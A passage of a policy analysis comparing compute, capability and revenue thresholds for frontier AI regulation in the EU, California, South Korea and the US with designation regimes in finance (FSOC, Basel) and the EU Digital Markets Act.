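| Staged: compute, then capability | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

"Compute or capability" covers every dangerous model in this example, because each criterion covers the ones the other misses. It requires only 12 tests, since the eight large models are covered without testing. The staged rule burdens the fewest harmless models but misses three dangerous ones: two that are too small to be tested and one that the test fails to identify.

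The best rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to cover a harmless one. If the two errors are equally bad, capability alone does best, with three errors, and the staged rule has four. If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad, "compute or capability" does best, with a weighted error total of 6, followed by capability alone with 12, compute alone with 25, the staged rule with 31, and "compute and cost" with 33.

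These totals leave out the cost of testing, which makes the two rules that test small models look better than they are. In reality, small models far outnumber large ones. Suppose the example included another 1,980 small, harmless models, and the test wrongly flagged one in ten of them, as it does with those already in the example. Both rules would require 1,980 more tests and cover 198 more harmless models. The other three rules' results would not change.

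A legislature could limit the extra work by requiring tests of small models only when there is a specific reason for suspicion. The EU's system is close to this, since the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP using the criteria in Annex XIII. A legislature could also require tests above a lower compute threshold than the one for the full duties, which would catch some efficient models but mean more testing.

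Belfield describes a longer staged process. Developers would notify the government and assess the risks before starting a very large training run. Independent bodies would test the resulting model, and regulators might eventually decide whether the developer could release it. Belfield expects the burden to be modest because only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year.

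His argument assumes that capability will continue to depend heavily on compute, and he concedes that it would be much weaker if training became significantly more efficient. Post-training has since made models from smaller runs much more capable, which increases the risk that some models that should be tested under a staged rule never will be.

### California's four kinds of threshold

In the California policy working group's final report of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues set out a more general way to choose between criteria. They sort thresholds by what each one measures and compare each kind with an existing law.

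| Kind of threshold | Example for AI | Comparison | The group's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Businesses with at most ten employees are exempt from some workplace-injury records | Generally undesirable |
| Cost | Training compute | Some factories need a permit if they can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Compute should not be used alone |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, if the tests can be trusted |
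| Impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms face stricter EU rules at 45 million monthly users | Promising, but developers may lack the data |

The group recommends starting with the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups might use headcount or revenue, while one worried about misuse might use tests of the relevant abilities. The legislature should then ask when the measured quantity becomes known, how easily people can agree on a measurement, and whether outsiders can check it. The group also wants legislatures to be able to replace a criterion as well as change its threshold.

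Laboratories can agree on how to measure the lead in a toy, and the toy can't affect the result, but there is no agreed way to measure a model's ability to help with a cyber attack. The group suggests that testing by the American and British government institutes and the capability thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks might provide some guidance.

It rejects general measures of a developer's size because small companies can build influential and risky models, as China's DeepSeek has shown, and because such measures may cover huge companies that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53, which California enacted three months later, nevertheless uses revenue. Its compute condition normally excludes companies that are only experimenting, such as a retailer trying out AI, because they don't train frontier models. But a small company with a dangerous frontier model still escapes the full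 duties.

SB 53 also does not use capability to decide coverage. Large frontier developers must assess their models for catastrophic risk, and test results can affect what they have to do, but not which developers the law covers.

### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act combines compute with two conditions that require judgement. The country enacted it on 21 January 2025, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of certain large-scale AI, set up a system to manage them, and report the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

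The decree that implements the Act defines which AI this covers. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI must have used at least 10^26 FLOP in training, apply cutting-edge technology and be likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a filing by a software industry group, also lists life and physical safety in the last condition and confirms that all three conditions must be met.

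An earlier draft, described in Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, left more to the minister. The AI had to exceed the compute threshold and meet criteria that the minister would publish, taking account of technical progress and risk. The final decree lists the conditions, so developers know them in advance, but it still gives no test for "cutting-edge" or "significant". These conditions can exempt a model above 10^26 FLOP once it falls behind the frontier, but they can't extend the law to a dangerous model below that threshold, as the Commission can by designation.

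Companies may treat the rule as a simple compute threshold anyway. BSA lists all three conditions but later writes that any AI above 10^26 FLOP will be covered. That contradicts its list. It may still be a sensible working assumption for a developer that can count operations but can't reliably tell whether it meets the other conditions.

According to BSA, a draft notice from the ministry would count all training-related computation, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but would let developers leave out work that made no "substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities. A company that brings an AI within the rule through a "substantial modification" would have to meet all the Article 32 duties. The draft does not define "substantial contribution" or "substantial modification".

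The Korean draft would partly close a gap in California's law. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and company B independently adds 3 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. On the natural reading of SB 53, neither company is a frontier developer. Under the Korean draft, B would owe the full duties if its modification was substantial and the model met the other two conditions, while A would owe none.

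BSA objects that B would have to assess risks from the original training without access to A's data or test results. It wants to limit B's duties to the risks of B's own modification. But then Article 32 would not require anyone to assess the risks from A's training, even though those risks remain in a model that the law considers dangerous enough to cover. Requiring A to give B the necessary information would address the objection better.

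The same Act uses an "or" rule for a lighter duty. A foreign company with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three thresholds. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, these are annual revenue of 1 trillion won ($662 million), AI service revenue of 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of a million daily users in the country. Broad coverage is easier to defend here because appointing a representative costs much less than managing a model's risks throughout its life.

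The Korean rule may change before anyone sees how well it works. The ministry has suspended most investigations and fines for at least a year. A working group set up in March 2026 is expected to consider whether training compute is still a suitable criterion, and BSA asked the ministry in August to postpone the notice until the group had finished. On 6 November, Korea's national AI strategy committee decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Ten days later, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported criticism that it was still unclear who owed which duties under the Act.

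### Federal bills in the United States

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would use a form of staged test. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, so the bill combines a fixed initial threshold with some agency judgement.

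The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 also starts from 10^26 operations, but its sponsors were still rewriting it at the end of November. Both bills will lapse if they don't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

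## Designation of systemically important firms in finance

Laws that combine numerical criteria with official judgement to decide which AI models they cover are too new to have much of a record. Financial regulators have used similar methods since the 2008 financial crisis, when trouble at a few large firms spread through the economy. American officials individually designated three insurers and a finance company as systemically important. Congress put banks under stricter supervision once they reached $50 billion in assets. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of bank regulators, ranks the largest banks by a score that supervisors can adjust.

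### The power over non-bank companies

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of US financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Section 113 lets FSOC place a financial company that isn't a bank, such as an insurer, under Federal Reserve supervision. The company then faces rules on its capital, ready cash and plans for an orderly failure.

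FSOC can designate a company if serious financial distress at the company could threaten the country's financial stability, or if the company's size, connections or mix of activities could do so. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, must agree.

The Dodd-Frank Act lists ten factors for FSOC to consider, such as how much the company has borrowed, its dealings with other large financial firms and how closely other agencies already regulate it. The list, like Annex XIII of the AI Act, does not weight the factors, so FSOC had to explain in guidance how it would use them.

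### The 2012 thresholds

FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012) set out a three-stage designation process. The first stage used six thresholds.

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total assets | $50 billion |
| Credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if the company defaults) | $30 billion |
| Liabilities on derivatives | $3.5 billion |
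| Total debt | $20 billion |
| Assets relative to equity | 15 to 1 |
| Debt due within a year, relative to assets | 10% |

A company moved to the second stage if it met the asset threshold and at least one other threshold. A company with $60 billion in assets and $21 billion in debt would move on, while one with $45 billion in assets and $40 billion in debt would not, although it might be more fragile.

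FSOC tested the debt threshold on past cases and found that it would have covered many of the firms that got into trouble in 2007 and 2008, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. Legislators who chose thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations had no comparable list of past AI disasters to test them against.

FSOC estimated that fewer than 50 companies met the thresholds. Meeting them only led to closer examination, much as Heim and Koessler recommend for training compute. In the second stage FSOC analysed information mostly available from public sources and other regulators, and in the third it asked the company for more. It could also consider a company that met none of the thresholds. For separate investment funds under one manager, it could look at their combined risk, which made splitting a fund less useful as a way to avoid designation.

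### MetLife's challenge

FSOC designated four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife (Paul, Weiss). It designated the first three in 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. Only MetLife, a large life insurer, challenged its designation in court.

MetLife's case shows how much work a single designation can take. FSOC told the company in July 2013 that it had reached the third stage of review. Over the following year, staff met with MetLife 12 times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. FSOC held a hearing in November 2014 and voted 9–1 for designation the next month, 17 months after the first notice. In 2012, FSOC had estimated that all companies together would spend about 1,000 hours a year supplying information under the rule.

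In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), federal judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded MetLife's designation. The Act allowed her to ask only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard under which courts normally defer to the agency. She rejected MetLife's argument that its large foreign business made it ineligible, but found three faults in FSOC's reasoning.

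The first concerned the likelihood of distress. In its 2012 guidance, FSOC said it would use three criteria (size, interconnectedness and the lack of substitutes) to assess how much damage a company's distress could do. It would use three others (borrowing, the risk of running out of cash and weak existing regulation) to assess how vulnerable the company was to distress. When it designated MetLife, FSOC used all six only to assess the damage. It denied having changed its approach, so it had given no reasons for the change.

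The second concerned the size of the damage. FSOC had promised to look for an impairment of the financial system severe enough to significantly damage the wider economy. Collyer found that it instead added up the amounts that others had at stake in MetLife and assumed that the losses would be grave. For example, investors held $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security and "could sustain losses", but FSOC never estimated how much they would lose. It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, which creditors could keep if MetLife didn't pay. FSOC replied that creditors selling the collateral might push down prices and hurt other firms, which is a reasonable worry, but it didn't estimate the size of that effect either.

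The third was FSOC's refusal to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The company claimed that the expense would run to billions of dollars and might weaken it. The Act tells FSOC to consider any other "risk-related factors" it deems appropriate, and Collyer held that these included cost.

Collyer was most persuasive on the first fault, because she didn't require FSOC to keep its guidance for ever, only to admit and explain any change. Her ruling on cost is more debatable, because Congress had expressly required cost-benefit analysis elsewhere in Dodd-Frank but not in section 113, and a company's compliance costs are only indirectly a risk to the financial system. *MetLife v FSOC AMICUS Brief of 15 LawProfs* (2015), filed before the ruling, argued that the designation easily met the deferential standard.

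Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reported that the government had promised to appeal. The government did appeal, but it dropped the case in January 2018 under a new administration, so no higher court settled the dispute.

The European Commission could face a similar problem, because EU courts also expect it to follow its published guidelines or explain why it hasn't. If it designated a protein model such as ESM3, it would have to reconcile the decision with its guidelines on which models are general-purpose. It would also need to compare the model with the most advanced ones, not just list its alarming abilities. The ruling on cost is less relevant because it depends on American case law and the wording of Dodd-Frank.

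### How GE Capital got out

GE Capital, the finance arm of the industrial company General Electric, shed its designation by becoming smaller. FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) describes what changed after 2012.

| Measure | End of 2012 | Early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion |
| Of which commercial paper (short-term debt sold to investors) | $43 billion | $5 billion |
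| Long-term debt | $269 billion | $159 billion |
| Share of the US commercial paper market | 3.3% | Less than 0.1% |

GE Capital sold about $272 billion of assets and reduced its total assets by more than half. Its short-term funding had worried FSOC in 2013 because many of the lenders were money market funds, which savers treat almost like bank accounts. If the company had failed to repay those funds, their investors might have rushed to withdraw. By the end of 2015, no money market fund held GE Capital's commercial paper.

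GE Capital asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) to rescind its designation on 31 March 2016, and FSOC did so on 28 June. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew called designation "a two-way process" in the Treasury's announcement. The Federal Reserve had already postponed some of its new requirements for the company until 2018, which the Bipartisan Policy Center compared to a suspended designation.

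GE Capital got out of designation mainly by reducing the risks that had led to it. If designation led the company to do this, the rule worked, even if the company's motive was to avoid regulation. But it is unclear how much of the change was due to designation. GE said it was selling because the market for its kind of finance company had changed, some businesses were worth more to other owners, prices were good, and it wanted to concentrate on industry.

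Some of the risk also moved to the parent. GE took over or guaranteed most of GE Capital's debt, so investors now depended on GE's ability to pay. GE Capital replaced its credit lines from 54 financial institutions with a single line from GE, which had its own lines from 44 institutions. FSOC accepted this because GE was an industrial company and less likely to fail at the same time as GE Capital, and because GE Capital had become a smaller part of GE.

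A financial firm may be able to escape designation by selling parts of its business, but an AI provider can't escape the compute presumption in a similar way because it can't reduce the compute already used to train a model. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) must also review every designation at least once a year, whereas under the AI Act the provider has to request a review.

### Changing guidance, unchanged law

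FSOC released AIG from designation in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018, which left no designated nonbank companies. It doesn't appear to have designated another since. Section 113 has stayed in force, but FSOC has repeatedly changed its approach to using it.

| Guidance | Try regulating risky activities first | Weigh costs against benefits | Assess the likelihood of distress |
|---|---|---|---|
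| 2012 | No | No | FSOC said no, but the court disagreed |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | No | No | No |
| 2026 proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Regulating activities means dealing with a dangerous practice wherever it occurs, usually through the agencies that already oversee the companies involved. Under the 2019 guidance, FSOC would designate a company only if that failed. FSOC also dropped the six numerical thresholds. In 2023, it removed all three conditions in the table and returned in important respects to its 2012 approach (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

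In March 2026, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) proposed restoring cost-benefit analysis and an assessment of the likelihood of distress in *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). FSOC would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the costs, and would quantify both where it reasonably could. It would assess the likelihood of distress but would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely, because failures of financial companies are hard to predict. It would also require a threat of "severe damage" to the economy, a stricter standard than in 2023.

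Under the proposal, FSOC would also tell a company under review, or its regulators, how to remove the threat, and would generally expect them to do so within 180 days. A company could then avoid designation by selling businesses, as GE Capital did to have its designation removed. The European Commission is stricter about AI models and doesn't let a provider avoid classification by promising safeguards. There is a good reason for the difference, since it is harder to reverse the sale of a business than to switch off a safeguard.

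The guidance has changed so often that official reviews tend to lag behind it. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of inspectors general, examined the 2023 process but appeared after FSOC had proposed to replace it. U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) reported in July that FSOC was still working on the final version. An account of FSOC's 29 September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), doesn't mention a vote to adopt it.

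A company trying to judge its chances of designation would therefore have had to predict election results as well as its own finances. FSOC's decisions are especially likely to change with elections because the Treasury Secretary, a political appointee, can veto a designation. In the EU, the Commission can designate AI models without a vote like FSOC's, but its guidelines are also easier to change than the law behind them.

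### The $50 billion line for banks

For banks, Congress originally set a size threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act. Every bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in assets faced stricter standards, without anyone having to show that the particular bank was dangerous. These standards included regular stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession.

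The rule gave banks near the threshold a reason to stay below it. New York Community Bancorp openly managed its assets, partly by selling loans, to keep its four-quarter average under $50 billion. In October 2015 it agreed to buy another bank, Astoria Financial, which would have taken it well past the threshold, but the two companies abandoned the deal at the end of 2016. A bank that expects to cross a costly threshold has reason to do so through a large purchase, because the extra income helps pay for compliance.

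The economists Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao looked for the same behaviour across the industry. They compared the actual distribution of bank sizes with the one they would expect without Dodd-Frank's thresholds. An unusual concentration of banks just below a threshold, known as bunching, suggests that some are holding back growth to avoid the rules above it. The more growth banks are willing to give up, the more those rules must cost them. The economists estimated that these costs were substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates.

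This method requires many banks of different sizes. It would be much harder to apply to frontier AI, where only a few developers are near any threshold and most don't publish their training compute. With so few developers, a gap in the data just above 10^25 FLOP could be due to chance.

Many bankers and legislators thought the $50 billion threshold was too low, because it covered regional banks whose failure was unlikely to endanger the whole system. In May 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion. Banks between $100 billion and $250 billion were no longer covered automatically, but the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to them. It did so in 2019 by sorting banks into categories, with the lightest requirements for the smallest banks in this range.

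### Silicon Valley Bank

The most severe test of the higher threshold came in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed after depositors tried to withdraw their money all at once. Its parent company had grown from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021, remaining above the old threshold but below the new one throughout.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its review of the failure, published in April 2023. The review blamed the bank's managers first, for neglecting basic risks from rising interest rates and nervous depositors. It found that supervisors had been slow to see the problems and to force the bank to fix them. It also concluded that the Federal Reserve's response to the 2018 law had contributed to the failure by lowering standards and encouraging supervisors to be less assertive.

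One example is the rule that large banks must hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that under the earlier rules, Silicon Valley Bank's parent would have been about 9% short of the requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. The old rules still might not have saved the bank, because it could have met the requirement by buying more long-term government bonds, whose value falls when interest rates rise. Losses on bonds of this kind were a large part of its trouble.

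Timing was a clearer weakness, because the bank grew so fast that it passed $100 billion well before the rules for its new category took full effect. It wasn't due to face its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. California's revenue threshold for AI developers has a similar delay.

The case also shows the risk of relying on a regulator's discretion below a fixed threshold. Congress had allowed the Federal Reserve to impose stricter standards on banks of this size, but the Federal Reserve chose lighter ones. The AI Act's power to designate models under 10^25 FLOP will likewise do little if the Commission rarely uses it.

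### The Basel score

The Basel Committee combines several measurements in a score for global systemically important banks, those whose failure could disrupt the world's financial system. Five categories each count for a fifth:

- size
- connections with other financial firms
- how hard the bank's services would be to replace
- complexity
- business across borders

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a worldwide sample of large banks. It expresses the result in basis points (hundredths of a percent), so a bank with 3% of the total scores 300. A bank with an overall score of at least 130 counts as globally important and must hold extra capital. The requirement starts at 1% of its risk-weighted assets and rises in steps to 1.5% at a score of 230, 2% at 330 and so on.

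Suppose a bank scores 300 for size, 350 for connections, 250 for replaceability, 500 for complexity and 300 for cross-border business. Its overall score is

(300 + 350 + 250 + 500 + 300) ÷ 5 = 340

and its extra requirement is 2%. If it cuts its complexity score by 11%, to 445, while other banks stay the same, its overall score falls to 329 and the requirement to 1.5%. With $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, the bank needs $5 billion less capital.

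Complexity depends partly on the face value of the bank's derivatives, and a bank can cancel some of these contracts with its trading partners shortly before the measurement date, traditionally the end of the year. Markus Behn and colleagues at the European Central Bank found that globally important banks reduced a range of the measured activities at year-end. The reductions were larger at banks with more to gain from a lower score and at those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. This practice, known as window dressing, can make a bank look less important than it is for the rest of the year.

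In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed that banks report most indicators as averages over the year. The bank in the example would then gain much less from a December reduction. If it cut its complexity score from 500 to 445 for only that month, the average would be about 495 and its overall score 339, so it would still need the full 2%.

Supervisors can also overrule the score, for example by adding a bank that falls below the cut-off. The Basel Committee intends this for exceptional cases and expects supervisors to document their reasons. Designation under the AI Act is similar, except that bank supervisors start from a calculated score, while the Commission has only the list of criteria in Annex XIII.

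The Basel score depends on each bank's share of the sample total, so the scores would stay the same if every bank doubled in size. A fixed compute threshold, by contrast, covers more models each year as training compute grows. An AI law could avoid this by measuring models against the frontier, but a developer would then need to know its competitors' figures to predict its own status, and AI developers publish far less than banks do.

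### Balance sheets and training runs

Financial regulators start with much better data than AI regulators. Large banks report their finances every quarter in a standard format, and outside auditors check their annual accounts. FSOC could run the first stage of its 2012 process using only information that was public or that regulators already had. AI developers have no comparable duty to publish audited figures for training compute.

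Only some AI thresholds are open to window dressing. A developer can't temporarily reduce a model's training compute the way a bank can reduce its derivatives in December and rebuild them in January. The American revenue thresholds are closer to the Basel case, because a company can postpone sales until January. Online platforms can similarly dispute which users count towards the thresholds in EU digital law.

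Slow designation is also probably a bigger problem for models than for firms. Financial designation covers a company, including the new products it develops later, while the AI Act classifies models. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows about sevenfold in the 17 months FSOC took to designate MetLife. If a Commission decision took that long, the provider might already have replaced the model, whereas an insurer would probably still be in much the same business.

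Financial regulation and AI regulation mean different things by systemic risk. Financial regulators worry about losses that spread from one firm to another, so FSOC and the Basel Committee consider connections as well as size. Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act departs from this tradition by focusing on the advanced capabilities of single models. Many institutions might rely on similar models that fail in the same way, even if none of those models is at the frontier. A regulator couldn't simply copy financial indicators to measure that danger, but it could ask which hospitals, banks and public agencies depend on the same model and how quickly they could replace it.

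## Gatekeepers and very large platforms in EU digital law

The AI Act's rebuttal procedure closely resembles the one in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022, and judges have already interpreted the DMA's version. The DMA places duties on "gatekeepers", large technology companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. For example, a gatekeeper may not stop businesses from selling more cheaply on their own websites. The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets certain numerical thresholds, but the company can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate companies below the thresholds.

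### Article 3 of the Digital Markets Act

Article 3 of the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), sets three requirements for gatekeepers, each with its own presumption.

| Requirement | Numbers that trigger the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last one, and the same service in at least three member states |
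| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and end users | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years |

The duties apply to particular services, such as a search engine, social network or operating system. A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate the company. The duties begin six months after the Commission lists the service.

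The third presumption makes the law slow to cover new services. A service that first passes both user thresholds in 2023 and stays above them can't trigger the presumption before the end of 2025.

Article 3(8) lets the Commission designate a company that meets the three requirements but not all the thresholds, after an investigation that it should try to finish within 12 months. The Commission considers "some or all" of a list of factors, including network effects, access to data and how hard it is for users to switch. That gives it more freedom than the AI Act, under which it must take all seven criteria in Annex XIII into account. If a company doesn't yet have an entrenched position but will foreseeably gain one, the Commission can impose only some of the duties. If a company persistently obstructs the investigation, the Commission can designate it based on the facts available.

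### The two rebuttal procedures

Both laws require "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that a company or model is "exceptionally" not what the numbers suggest. They differ in what happens next.

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | The service does not meet the requirements because of the circumstances in which it operates | The model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics |
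| Where the word "manifestly" appears | In Article 3(5) itself | Only in the Commission's guidelines |
| If the arguments are strong but not conclusive | The Commission can investigate, aiming to finish within five months | No separate investigation stage |
| Duties while the case is pending | None for that service until six months after listing | Full duties once the model passes the threshold |
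| Later review | At any time if the facts change substantially, and at least every three years | On request after six months, but only for designated models |

A long procedure therefore hurts an AI provider but can help a platform.

### ByteDance's challenge

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued that it wasn't a gatekeeper. The Commission rejected its arguments without an investigation and designated ByteDance on 5 September. TikTok had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the user threshold. According to Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling*, ByteDance was the only gatekeeper whose EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, so it qualified on market value instead.

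ByteDance sued in November 2023. The General Court (2024), the lower of the EU's two courts, first considered what evidence a company may use to rebut the presumptions. Under the DMA's preamble, the Commission should consider only evidence directly related to the numerical criteria. The court held that this evidence need not be numerical. It noted that the preamble mentions only one fact relevant to the third presumption, the number of years for which the company met the thresholds. That fact also triggers the presumption, so nobody could ever rebut it if no other evidence counted. The Commission may still disregard economic arguments about market definition or the efficiencies of a company's conduct.

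The second question was how strong the evidence must be. ByteDance argued that raising doubts should be enough to make the Commission investigate. The General Court held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. It based this standard on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". At this stage, the company doesn't have to disprove the presumption conclusively.

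ByteDance's particular arguments also failed, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2024). ByteDance said that its market value came mostly from China and that its EU turnover was low. The judges replied that its market value and its many European users showed that it had financial resources and the potential to earn much more in the EU.

ByteDance also said that many TikTok users also used other networks, and that TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram. But TikTok had quickly reached half their size, and young users spent more time on it than on its competitors. ByteDance also called itself a challenger whose rivals had copied its product. The judges agreed that this was true in 2018, but found that TikTok had since strengthened its position despite the copies. They also found some errors in the Commission's assessment, but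 none serious enough to change the result.

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which heard the case in May 2026. According to Courthouse News, ByteDance told the judges that the presumptions were catching fast-growing challengers as well as entrenched companies. The Commission replied that the law was meant to stop platforms before they became untouchable.

On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the court to rule against ByteDance. According to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, the judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases and were expected to rule in the coming months.

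Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, examines how Biondi would apply the standard of proof. A company's arguments would have to be "genuinely compelling", with no easily identifiable weaknesses. If they were, the Commission would have to investigate, although under Article 3(5) it only "may" do so. Schrepel searched 1,061 EU judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance ruling. In ordinary competition law, the authority has to prove its case, and a company can introduce new evidence even in court. Schrepel attributes the reversed burden of proof to the DMA's design rather than to a mistake by Biondi.

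The opinion gives AI providers an argument against the Commission's guidelines. According to Schrepel, Biondi called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" unfortunate but kept the court's standard. If the higher court agrees, the standard will depend mainly on the word "manifestly", which appears in the guidelines but not in Article 52 of the AI Act. The Commission would reply that the two procedures are otherwise so similar that the same test should apply.

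Biondi would also require companies to submit all their rebuttal evidence with the notification. This is reasonable for a platform, which has at least three years of user figures by then, but it would be much harder for an AI provider that has only forecasts.

### Services that escaped designation

The presumption has been easier to rebut than ByteDance's failure suggests. *TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act* (Kroet, 2024) reported that the first round of designations covered 22 services run by six companies. Another seven, about a quarter of the 29 services that met the thresholds, avoided designation.

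| Service | Procedure | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Rebuttal rejected at once | 9 weeks from notification | Designated |
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | Rebuttal accepted at once | 9 weeks from notification | Not designated |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Rebuttal investigated | 5 months from the start of the investigation | Not designated |
| iPadOS | Investigated below the thresholds | Nearly 8 months from the start of the investigation | Designated |

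Microsoft mainly argued that its search engine Bing and browser Edge were tiny beside Google Search and Chrome. The DMA's preamble allows this comparison, since it says the Commission may consider a service's importance relative to the overall scale of such services. For Apple's messaging service, iMessage, it seems to have mattered that few businesses used it to reach customers and that Europeans used WhatsApp far more.

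These cases suggest that a large service can avoid designation if its rivals are much larger, though being half the size of the leaders was not enough for TikTok. An AI provider would make a similar comparison, using test scores instead of user numbers. But a low average score is harder to interpret than a low market share, because a model that scores low on average can still have one dangerous ability.

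The Commission did not designate iMessage, but Apple still objected to its finding that iMessage was a type of messaging service covered by the law. In July 2026 the General Court refused to consider the objection because the finding imposed no duties on Apple while iMessage remained undesignated.

On 29 April 2024, the Commission designated iPadOS, the iPad's operating system, even though it had too few end users to trigger the presumption. It had eleven times the required number of business users. The Commission expected the number of end users to rise and found that both groups were locked in. App developers, for instance, could hardly ignore the iPad's large and lucrative audience. The Commission could use the user numbers to show exactly how close iPadOS was to the presumption. It would not be able to use training compute in the same way to support designating a small but capable AI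 model.

### How Marketplace left the list

The Commission removed Meta's Marketplace, the part of Facebook where people buy and sell goods, from the list in April 2025 because it no longer had enough business users, according to a spokesperson cited in Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026). Meta had contributed to the fall in users by acting against businesses that sold to consumers on Marketplace. It changed the quantity that the law measures, much as GE Capital did when it sold assets to escape financial designation.

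Meta had also challenged the original decision. On 3 June 2026 the General Court annulled Marketplace's designation but upheld that of Messenger, Meta's chat service, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission had failed to take recent developments at Marketplace into account, according to MLex's *Meta sees EU judges annul Marketplace designation under the DMA* (2026).

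In *EU court partially sides with Meta*, Desmarais and Hajdari (2026) call the ruling largely procedural because Marketplace had left the list a year earlier. The result was still unsatisfactory for Meta, which had been subject to duties for about 13 months under a decision that the judges later annulled.

### Dividing a service to stay below the thresholds

Article 13 of the DMA forbids a company to split a service "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to avoid the thresholds. The Commission can demand information if it suspects such a split, and can designate the company despite it. The law also treats companies under common control as a single undertaking, so a company can't avoid the thresholds by using subsidiaries.

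Suppose an online marketplace with 60 million users splits into a clothing site and a furniture site. Each has 35 million users, because 10 million people use both, so neither reaches the 45 million threshold. If the company made the split to avoid the law, the Commission could count all 60 million users together. If the company had ordinary business reasons, the ban on splitting a service to avoid the law would not apply, and the Commission would have to argue that the two sites were really one service.

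Apple's app stores raised that second question, since Apple had separate stores for different devices before the DMA existed. Apple runs one each for the iPhone, iPad, Apple Watch, Mac and Apple TV, and argued that these were five services, of which only the iPhone store met the thresholds. The General Court rejected that argument on 8 July 2026. It found that all five stores have the same purpose, connecting app developers with users, and that their differences mostly come from the devices, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026).

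Apple had made a similar argument about Safari, claiming that it was three separate browsers, for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. The Commission rejected the argument and quoted Apple's advertising: "Same Safari. Different device." Apple did not challenge Safari's designation in its case before the General Court (2026).

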